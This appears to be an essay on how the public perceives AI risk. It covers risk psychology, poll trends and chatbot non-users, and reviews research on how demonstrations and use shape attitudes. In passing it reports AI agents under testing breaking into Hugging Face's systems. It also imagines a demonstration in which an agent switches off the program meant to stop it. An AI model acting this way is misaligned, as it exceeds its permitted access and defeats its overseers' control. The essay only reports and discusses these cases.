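Slovic's results compare hazards, so they help to explain why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do, but not why one person fears AI and her neighbor doesn't. They also don't show that dread is irrational. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns, such as whether the people exposed to a danger had agreed to it.

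Vivid cases also raise perceived risk. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of availability, which is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma. Asthma killed about 20 times as many, but most asthma deaths don't make the news as tornadoes do.

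In the October poll that ABC News reported, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. AI agents had carried out a well-publicized hack that summer, so availability may have raised the first figure. But the hack was also good evidence that AI can hack computers, so it was reasonable for people to update their views because of it. Availability may also make people underestimate risks without precedents, such as AI causing extinction, because they have no cases to remember.

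Most people hear about a hazard from reporters, officials, campaigners and friends rather than seeing it for themselves. Each source passes on some details, drops others and adds an opinion. Roger Kasperson and colleagues described in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) how this process can make people more or less alarmed. People's reactions then have consequences, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new laws, which also become news.

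The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the classic example. Slovic pointed out that it killed nobody at the time and would cause few if any later cancer deaths, yet it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. People took it as a sign of what the technology could do. A train crash may kill many people without having this effect, because people already know roughly how dangerous trains are.

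Social amplification is easier to recognize afterwards than to predict. Most AI incidents disappear from the news within days, and Kasperson and colleagues' framework gives no way to tell in advance which ones will stay. The word "amplification" can also mislead, because it suggests that there is a correct level of alarm and that the public has exceeded it. Engineers could estimate the radiation released at Three Mile Island, but there is no such measurement for the loss of control over AI, so anyone who says the media have exaggerated that risk is relying on a forecast.

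### Why interest fades

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), soon after Americans had become excited about the environment. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists care about the problem, though it may already be serious. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, some feel threatened, others get bored, and attention moves to a new problem. Some attention to the old one remains, because the laws and agencies created in the excited period survive and interest occasionally revives.

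Downs thought a problem goes through this cycle only when most people do not suffer much from it, the arrangements that cause it also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself. AI meets the second condition and, for now, probably the first. It does not obviously meet the third, since AI companies release products and make headlines every month. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than Downs's account suggests.

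His theory is about attention, so it is hard to test with polls about concern. Someone can stop reading about AI and still tell a pollster they are "very concerned". A proper test would measure every few months how much attention people pay to AI.

People may also worry less about AI because they are worried about other things. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) wrote of a "finite pool of worry", meaning that as people worry more about one thing, they worry less about others. She cited a study of farmers in Argentina who had become more worried about politics and less worried about the climate, although the climate risk was no smaller. In Britain, AI competes with other widespread concerns. In a June survey of adults by the national statistics office (ONS, 2026), 88% chose the cost of living as an important issue facing the country, 78% chose the National Health Service and 70% chose the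 economy.

People's capacity for worry may be less limited than the phrase "finite pool of worry" suggests. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed British adults before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their worry about climate change. Some worries also increase others. In the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, 54% of British adults were worried about employment, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier, and one in three thought that AI could put their job at risk. A weak job market gives that third another reason to think about AI. Worry about the cost of living might do the same for people who expect AI to lower their wages.

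### Does the public swing between dismissal and alarm?

Researchers need to ask the same question over several years to see large changes in public opinion. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI is rare because most surveys are run only once. The best American series comes from Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

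| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among all adults jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, then barely changed for three years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so most people had probably not tried it yet. By the next survey they had heard a great deal about it, and the CAIS statement on extinction had come out. The timing cannot show whether the product, the warnings or the general publicity made people more concerned. The group that was equally concerned and excited shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5, so most of the change came from people with mixed feelings.

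The 2021 figure is slightly less comparable with the others because the question was worded differently. It began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Later surveys dropped the explanation. This probably made little difference, because the result rose by only one point in 2022, when the survey used the new wording. The jump came between two later surveys with identical wording.

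Concern in this series rose and did not come back down, even though the news about AI changed constantly. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) presents a poll series that shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Respondents chose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve life and the other about its risks. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. With only four surveys in six years, though, the series could easily have missed a short panic.

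From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The two changes nearly canceled out in the total. Results for single age groups are less precise than the total, but concern in the older group fell with each survey, from 59% to 56%, 52% and 47%, so the decline is probably not due to chance.

Some of this fall comes from people moving between age groups. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were still children in 2023, and about a fifth of those aged 50 to 64 were in the next younger group. That younger group was less concerned (48%), but replacing a fifth of the older group with people from it would lower a figure of 59% by only about 2 points. Most of the fall must have another cause, which the survey does not identify.

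Young adults may be thinking of their careers. In the same survey by Pew Research Center, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Gallup (2026) asked a similar question about the next 10 years and found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. But in the Pew survey, expectations of job loss also rose by 3 points among people aged 50 to 64, whose general concern was falling, so growing optimism about jobs does not explain why they became less concerned.

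### Summer and autumn 2026

Pew last measured general concern about AI in June 2026, just before events that would have been a good test of public reactions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and neither company knew at first. In September, people in the industry issued a series of warnings. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax".

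The episode resembles what Kasperson and colleagues described. Hardly anyone outside the two companies noticed the break-in directly, but well-known people interpreted it for the public, and they disagreed. In a September poll described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

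Many headlines from that month describe a frightened public. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll measured how likely people thought this was, not how much it worried them, so "terrified" overstates the result. The poll also doesn't show a rise, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

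YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares US results from 2026 with those from 2023. Concern that AI could cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). The rise among liberals could have come at any point in those three years, so the September warnings can't be credited with all of it. YouGov published a second poll, conducted from September 18 to 21, with the headline claim that concerns were "rising quickly".

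YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. In an earlier YouGov poll, conducted in December, 75% of British adults were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. With concern this widespread, any further rise will mainly be in how strongly people feel, and a headline figure that combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned may miss it.

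Americans' answers to other questions changed much less. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed. The March poll came before both the break-in and the warnings, so the comparison is fair. However, the question was about people's "day-to-day lives", so steady answers are compatible with growing fear about humanity's survival. A retired teacher who reads about rogue AI agents may become much more worried about the future without expecting any difference to her own week.

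The monthly figures that Reuters reported are harder to interpret. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since polling on the question began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance.

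Polls from October to December suggest that the concern lasted. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October. More people worried that AI was moving too fast, and young adults led a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and education. This is the strongest evidence of a change in 2026 because it comes from a large probability sample. Pew's older series ends in June, so the plateau it shows may not have lasted into the autumn.

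In December, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 52% of Americans considered AI bad for humanity, up from 47% in August, according to Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026). If these polls were about as large as the pollster's September poll, a 5-point rise is slightly more than chance would usually produce. On a separate question about society, the share who saw a positive impact rose less, from 11% in September to 13% in December, according to Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

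Almost all of the December rise came from Democrats. In August, 49% of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was bad for humanity. By December, 60% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans did. In between, AI had become an issue in the congressional elections, which the Democrats won after promising tighter controls. People often take their view of a complicated subject from politicians they trust, so some Democrats may have been following their party rather than the news about AI. Voters who were already alarmed about AI may also have become Democrats. The poll results fit either explanation.

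The December result does not show whether September's alarm had lasted or been renewed. Lenta.ru mentions recent failures in important transport and banking systems as background to the result. These failures and the election campaign may have renewed interest that would otherwise have faded. Downs gave no timetable for his cycle, so three months of continued concern do not refute it.

Joining different polls to fill the gaps in these series can suggest a change in opinion that may not have happened. In October, ABC News reported that 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 6 points more than the figure in The Argument's poll in May and June. But The Argument polled registered voters, not all adults. It also asked whether extinction was likely, and people can see a high risk of extinction without thinking it likely.

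### What a stable total can hide

Individual people can change their views even when the overall percentage stays the same. In Pew's surveys, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026. These could be the same people, or 20 of every 100 adults could have become concerned while another 20 stopped being concerned. The total shows only the difference between the two groups. In the most extreme case, all 48 of every 100 adults who were not concerned in 2023 would have become concerned, and 48 of the 52 who were concerned would have changed their minds, so 96 would have switched sides without changing the total.

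Nobody believes this happened, but the totals can't rule it out, so they can't refute the claim that individuals swing between dismissal and alarm. They show only that people did not all swing at the same time. The figures by age and party narrow the possibilities somewhat, because they show that opinion in some groups moved in opposite directions. But they don't show which people within each group changed their minds. The 47% of Republicans who thought AI was bad for humanity in December may include many who had not thought so in August.

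Researchers can tell whose views have changed only by interviewing the same people more than once. Asking people once whether they have become more worried is unreliable, because they remember their past opinions badly and tend to assume they have always held their current views. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could in principle follow members who answered in more than one year, but the percentages it publishes for each year describe everyone who answered that time.

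Repeated interviews have their own problem, because random answers can look like changes of opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse discovered this in the 1960s when he studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers each time. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two. But on a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the answers differed no more over the longer period. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on that question and answered almost at random.

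Some people's answers about AI probably change between interviews even when their views have not. A man who is about equally excited and concerned may choose "more concerned" the day after a bad news story and "equally" a week later, and two interviews would record this as a change of mind. Finding real swings takes at least three interviews, preferably one before a major incident and two after it. Some studies have interviewed chatbot users more than once, but a test of the swing would also have to include people who do not use AI. If the common account is right, the same people should be calm in the first interview, alarmed in the second and calm again in the third.

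## Reaching people who do not use AI

About half of American adults do not use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used them in February, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% of adults used one every day. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but probably not in 2026, so the real growth may be larger.

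Some of Pew's non-users have therefore tried a chatbot. Someone who has never seen a chatbot needs a different explanation from someone who found an old one useless, so it helps to ask people whether they have tried one, and when.

### Who they are and what keeps them away

Chatbot use varies most by age. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 77% of adults aged 65 and over said they do not use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Three in ten people aged 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots. Among lower-income adults, 59% do not use them, compared with 34% of upper-income adults. Use barely differs by political party.

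Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons, and they rated each one separately.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

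People may have chosen "not interested" for different reasons. The list had no option for people who object to AI on principle, so an illustrator who is angry that companies trained AI on her work might have chosen it as the closest match. A retired man who cannot think of anything to ask a chatbot might have chosen it too. Seeing AI do useful tasks could interest him but would not answer her objection.

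Only 5% of non-users said they were extremely or very likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 16% said somewhat likely. Another 67% said not too likely or not at all likely, and the rest were unsure. An explanation that works only for people who have used AI will miss most of this group for at least another year.

The UK government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over and found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. The figure was 75% among people with a degree and 19% among those with no qualifications. When asked why they didn't use it, 44% of non-users said they preferred to do things without AI, 33% were worried about privacy or security, 32% felt they did not know enough about AI, and 31% worried that it might not be accurate. This question appeared only in the online survey, so it missed about one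 in seven non-users, who filled in a paper form and may well have been the least comfortable with computers.

The ranking of non-users' reasons for not using AI depends partly on how many reasons they can give. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which reports non-users' main reason across the European Union, 64% said they had no need for generative AI and only 7% named privacy and security. Spain's statistics office, INE, let people give several reasons, and 67.1% said they had no need for it while 43.8% were concerned about privacy, security or protection. Spaniards may differ from other Europeans, but probably not by enough to explain the gap in privacy concerns. Many people seem to worry about privacy even though it isn't their main reason for not using AI, and someone who persuades them that AI is useful will still have to address that worry.

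Many people who don't use chatbots still come across AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries without using a chatbot. The true share is probably much higher, because some chatbot users will not read the summaries. A summary that someone read recently is a good place to start a conversation, because they have already seen AI's writing, perhaps without realizing it.

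Non-users are hard to find through online panels. In the British survey *Large Language Models in the UK*, which recruited people through a website for research participants, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC. If an organization recruits through such a website to test a leaflet for non-users, most of the people it reaches will already have used a chatbot.

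### What a description leaves out

People who have never used AI know it from news, friends and films. Even accurate descriptions can leave them with a poor sense of how often things go wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem with simple gambles, and *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews the results.

In a typical experiment, some participants read the exact odds of two options, while others learn what the options do by pressing two unmarked buttons as often as they like before choosing. In a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, one option was a sure loss of 3 and the other was a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who pressed the buttons. People who read the odds acted as if the large loss was more likely than it was, while those who pressed the buttons acted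 as if it was less likely. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most people with experience behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

Fox and Hadar objected to this interpretation in 2006, as Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. People who press a button only a few times may never see the rare outcome, so they may be judging their own small sample sensibly. Barron and Ursino argue that this does not account for the whole gap. Still, a small sample would be enough to mislead someone trying a chatbot.

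Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer once in every 100 questions. A woman who asks it 20 questions has an 82% chance of seeing no such answer, and she may decide that the warnings were exaggerated. Her neighbor, who has never used a chatbot but has read about a man harmed by its medical advice, may think such answers are common. Using the chatbot would show the neighbor that they are not, but he could then decide, as she did, that the warnings were exaggerated.

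People learn more about common AI failures from using AI than from reading about them. Someone who has only read that chatbots make things up may expect a wrong answer to sound confused. After seeing a chatbot make a few mistakes on subjects he knows well, he will have noticed that its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. But no amount of use will show him how likely AI is to escape human control. The experiments with gambles don't help with that risk either, because they relied on known odds.

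Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) that people adopt an innovation more readily if they can first try it on a small scale, a property he called trialability. Iowa farmers, for example, tested hybrid corn on part of their land before planting the whole farm with it. Chatbots are very easy to try, since many are free and a first question takes a minute. Yet two-thirds of American non-users don't expect to try one soon, so difficulty of trying one cannot be what stops most of them. Rogers also thought that people must see some advantage over what they already do, which fits the large share of non-users who are not interested.

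Rogers was explaining why people adopt technologies, which is different from how well they judge the risks. A farmer could learn from a test plot within a season how much corn he would get, but nobody can learn from an afternoon with a chatbot what AI will do to wages.

People who have not used AI can also get their ideas about it from fiction. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, people hope machines will free them from work but fear machines will make them unnecessary. They also hope to use machines to dominate others but fear the machines will rise up. Fiction can therefore make people too hopeful as well as too frightened.

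The image of AI as robots may also matter less than it used to. In a British survey that Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan published in 2019, a quarter of people described robots when asked to explain AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 8% of Americans named robots or science fiction first. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, but some people who would once have thought of robots probably now think of chatbots. Pew's figure is for all adults, and the share could be higher among people who have never used a chatbot.

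### The nanotechnology experiment

If people are wary of AI because it is unfamiliar, learning about it should make them more favorable. Researchers expected the same of nanotechnology, the making of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls in the 2000s found that few Americans had heard much about it, but that most who had were in favor. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested whether information would make the rest favor it too.

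In December 2006, researchers surveyed about 1,850 American adults, drawn at random from a large research panel. Everyone read two sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. About 1,500 people read nothing else. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe and invisible devices that could spy on people. The order of the two paragraphs varied at random. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether they would be slightly or much greater.

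The researchers also measured people's values. The two most relevant groups are "hierarchical individualists", who accept differences in rank and want to leave people and markets alone, and "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective responsibility. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

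| Group | Read the introduction only | Also read about benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change the overall average. Without it, the two cultural groups gave similar answers. Among people who read the same two paragraphs, individualists were more favorable and communitarians were less favorable.

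The informed groups differed by only 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each was a fraction of 350 people. The experiment also compared different people, so it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. It is still good evidence against the idea that balanced information brings everyone closer to approval, because the average didn't move at all.

Of the people who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology before the survey, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the well-informed group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can't explain that. Kahan and colleagues concluded that some people's values both made them relaxed about risk and led them to read about new technology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people who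 are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about it before others do.

This is a selection effect, and it applies to claims that AI users are happier about AI than non-users. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), found no evidence for the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that support grows with awareness. An AI company is relying on that hypothesis if it expects the remaining half of the country to become as enthusiastic as its first customers.

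The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. Participants read about nanotechnology for about a minute and never used it, so the experiment did not test the effect of direct experience. Most had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before. Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, so reading two more paragraphs about it would add little.

People who know more about AI are also only slightly more favorable toward it, whereas researchers had to explain why people familiar with nanotechnology were so favorable. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. About four in ten in both groups expected a negative effect. Young adults use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic.

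It is also unclear which values would divide people over AI. Worries about surveillance or children could appeal to both individualists and communitarians. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties had hardly differed in 2024. This gap looks a little like what we would expect from the experiment, but party loyalty could also explain it.

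A follow-up by Kahan and Rejeski (2009), *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, is more useful to someone planning a demonstration. It reports that the example of nanotechnology people had in mind changed how they read the same balanced information. When the example was consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and communitarians more risk, but the pattern reversed when it was monitoring pollution. Examples in which nanotechnology protected people from something frightening, such as arsenic in groundwater or a biological attack, made nanotechnology seem riskier. We can't assume AI works the same way, but if it does, a demonstration of AI detecting bioweapons could leave an audience more afraid of AI. Showing two unrelated uses is an easy precaution.

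### Choosing how to show AI to a non-user

No established body of research compares ways of introducing AI to people who don't use it. Most of the evidence below comes from self-driving cars, physics classes and a climate film, so it can suggest approaches to try but not how well they will work.

**A guided first try** suits people who don't know how to use a chatbot. Not knowing how is at least a minor reason for 55% of American non-users. The guide can use her own account so that the newcomer doesn't have to sign up or give personal details. The best questions are about something the newcomer knows well, because he can judge the answers himself. A retired plumber, for example, could ask about a boiler he repaired for 30 years.

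A free chatbot can mislead him because it may run on a much weaker model than the best available. A wrong answer about the boiler may convince him that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, while a perfect one may lead him to trust its advice about his medication. The guide should tell him which model he is using and let him ask several kinds of question, including one that the chatbot is likely to get wrong. Even then, he will not have seen AI work for hours on its own.

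Zhigang Xu and colleagues (2018) gave 300 students a ride in a self-driving car and found that they trusted such cars more afterwards. The students had good reason to be less nervous about an ordinary trip. But one uneventful ride is little evidence of how the car would handle a child running into the road, so their trust may have increased more than it should have. A single good session with a chatbot could also lead people to trust it too much.

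A live demonstration reaches people who don't want to use AI themselves. The presenter can clone her own voice in front of the audience. This explains a scam call better than a warning does, and it requires nobody else's data. If the audience chooses what the voice says, they are less likely to suspect a trick.

People may learn little from a demonstration if they only watch it. Catherine Crouch and colleagues (2004) studied demonstrations in physics classes and found that students who simply watched understood the ideas hardly better than students who had not seen the demonstration. Students who first predicted what would happen did better. A presenter can easily copy this by having everyone write down a guess before the demonstration starts. The presenter can also learn from wrong guesses what people believed.

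Demonstrations of AI failures need more context than demonstrations of successes. If a presenter shows an AI agent switching off the program that is supposed to stop it, the audience needs to know whether someone had told the agent to finish its task at any cost, and how often it behaved well in the same situation. Without those facts, people may wrongly think that AI always does this. Some will later find out about the instruction and wrongly decide that the danger was fake.

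**A recorded demonstration** can compress a day of an agent's work into two minutes and show systems that would be too expensive or unsafe to run in a library. Every audience sees the same thing, which makes the demonstration easier to test. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2020) found that physics students learned more from well-made videos of demonstrations than from live versions, and enjoyed them about as much. This may not hold for AI, because viewers may suspect that the video itself is AI-generated.

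The main danger with recordings is that presenters can choose which attempts to show. If a system fails once in ten attempts, a presenter who records 22 attempts has a 90% chance of catching at least one failure, and can show only that one. Companies can also choose what makes their systems look good. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its model Gemini seemed to chat fluently about what was on camera. Google had used still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays. For either kind of video, a caption giving the number of attempts and listing any cuts would prevent most of this.

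**An analogy** needs no equipment and can correct a specific mistake, but it also brings in features that don't apply. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner (1983) taught people about electricity by comparing it to either flowing water or a moving crowd. Each analogy helped only with the problems it fitted. People who learned the water analogy did better on problems about batteries, and people who learned the crowd analogy did better on problems about resistors.

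A chatbot is a bit like a well-read new assistant who would rather guess than admit ignorance. The comparison helps explain why chatbots make confident mistakes and why people should check their work. But it also wrongly suggests that a chatbot will remember being corrected and can be held responsible. Explainers should point out these limits or offer a second comparison with different flaws.

It is less certain whether an analogy changes what people want done about a problem. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) found that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favor tougher enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment and found no such effect.

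A story is often the best way to reach people who aren't interested in the technology, because it can be about someone like them. Someone who has never used AI can still lose money to a scam that uses a cloned voice. But a story shows only that something can happen, not how often, and listeners may easily conclude that it usually does.

Stories can also increase worry without making the danger seem more likely. Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinema audiences about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events, and they had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A dramatic story about AI escaping human control could easily have the same effects. Anyone who tells one should say which parts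 have already happened, which researchers have seen only in tests, and which are invented.

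## What changes when people use a chatbot

Direct experience, meaning using an AI system yourself, teaches people about one product. It may also change how they think about AI in general, which researchers call spillover. People who explain AI risk need to know how much spillover to expect, because most AI risks never show up in a chat.

People who use chatbots may have held different views from non-users before they started, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to show what chatbot use changes. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, but they last minutes or days. Repeated surveys of the same people can cover years, but respondents choose for themselves whether to use AI.

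### Experiments with chatbot use

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when ChatGPT was about five months old and many people had never used anything like it. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and the others had none. Those who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities.

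Using a chatbot had a limited effect on participants' views of other AI. They were less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but just as afraid of more abstract or speculative uses. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. With only 220 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

People can become less afraid of AI without gaining a more accurate view of it. Those who had a harmless conversation with a chatbot had some reason to be less afraid of that chatbot. Oddly, they also became less afraid of medical AI, though they had learned almost nothing about whether a different AI system can read an X-ray.

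In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had participants use ChatGPT in a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions. Using it made them more accepting of AI, and the increase was greatest when the researchers guided them to explore ChatGPT without a practical goal. This kind of use also encouraged "solutionism", the idea that technology can solve every major problem, and some participants developed uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

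These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different beliefs. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, people became more critical of what the chatbot could already do, while in the other they became less critical about the future. A person can find a chatbot clumsy and still expect its successors to cure cancer. The type of use may matter too, since people who ask ChatGPT about a train connection will find out when they travel if it was wrong, but people who ask for a poem have no clear way to tell when it has failed.

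Longer contact with a chatbot does not necessarily have a larger effect on people's attitudes toward AI in general. In an experiment with 52 people, five days of friendly conversation with a chatbot made the technology seem more empathetic and more alive to them, but their general attitudes toward AI stayed the same.

Using AI can make people both more worried and more hopeful. In an experiment on workplace writing tasks, ChatGPT reduced the time people took by 40% and improved the quality of their work by 18%. Their concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily. A poll that asks which of the two feelings is stronger, as Pew's long-running question does, could miss such a change.

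### What stronger AI might change

Schmidt and colleagues tested a model from the first months of public chatbots, and Flaßhoff and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier. In both experiments, people held conversations rather than giving an AI agent a task and coming back hours later to see what it had done.

GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that a beginner could notice, which may be why its users became more realistic about its abilities. A newer model might make no such mistakes in half an hour of use, so a beginner could come away trusting it too much. Agents could also change how use affects people's fear. Finding that a chatbot politely answers questions is reassuring, but watching an agent open one's email and start replying may not be.

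Descriptions of an AI system may also shape people's experience of it more as systems improve. In an experiment reported by MIT News in 2023, researchers told 310 people either that a chatbot had no motives, that it cared about them, or that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program that follows fixed rules. People who believed the chatbot cared about them found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and people's beliefs about the chatbot made more difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. One explanation is that someone who expects a friend writes warmly, and a more flexible chatbot replies warmly.

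Two old systems are not enough to establish a trend. Still, anyone who cites these experiments should say which model people used, because trying AI now may affect people differently than it did in 2023.

### The same people before and after ChatGPT

For a Danish survey, researchers asked 5,899 people in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, whether the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks, and asked them again in 2024. By then 20% had used ChatGPT, but only 13% of those users did so often.

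In 2022, 62% of the people who would later try ChatGPT thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of those who would not. This gap of 27 percentage points is a selection effect, meaning a difference that helps explain who started using ChatGPT and cannot have been caused by using it. A survey conducted only in 2024 would probably have found a large gap too, and many readers would have assumed that using ChatGPT had caused it.

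Using ChatGPT did seem to matter for people who had been unsure in 2022. Among those who went on to try it, 29% had decided by 2024 that the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of those who had not. Differences in age, sex, education and diabetes did not account for this gap. But the people who tried ChatGPT may also have read more about AI or had more enthusiastic friends, so using it may not explain all 15 points.

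The survey found no sign that using ChatGPT made people who already had an opinion more positive or more negative. It only made them less likely to become unsure. Unsure people who tried ChatGPT shifted toward a positive view, but before the researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population, they were also more likely than non-users to decide that the risks were greater. Trying a chatbot may therefore help people form an opinion, though not always a favorable one.

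The participants were not typical Danes. About half had diabetes, and the average age was 61 among users and 66 among non-users. They were judging AI in hospitals and clinics, where most had presumably not used ChatGPT. Their answers don't show whether using ChatGPT changed their views on jobs or human extinction.

Over the same two years, the group as a whole became more negative. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more negative, but users less so. Four in five participants had never used ChatGPT, so most of the change must have come from something other than their own use of it.

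### Fear of losing a job

AI use appears less reassuring in surveys of workers. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports on four waves of a Gallup survey of employed Americans between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or a few times a year to say their job would very probably disappear within five years. In most waves, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought this very likely, so even among frequent users, most did not expect it.

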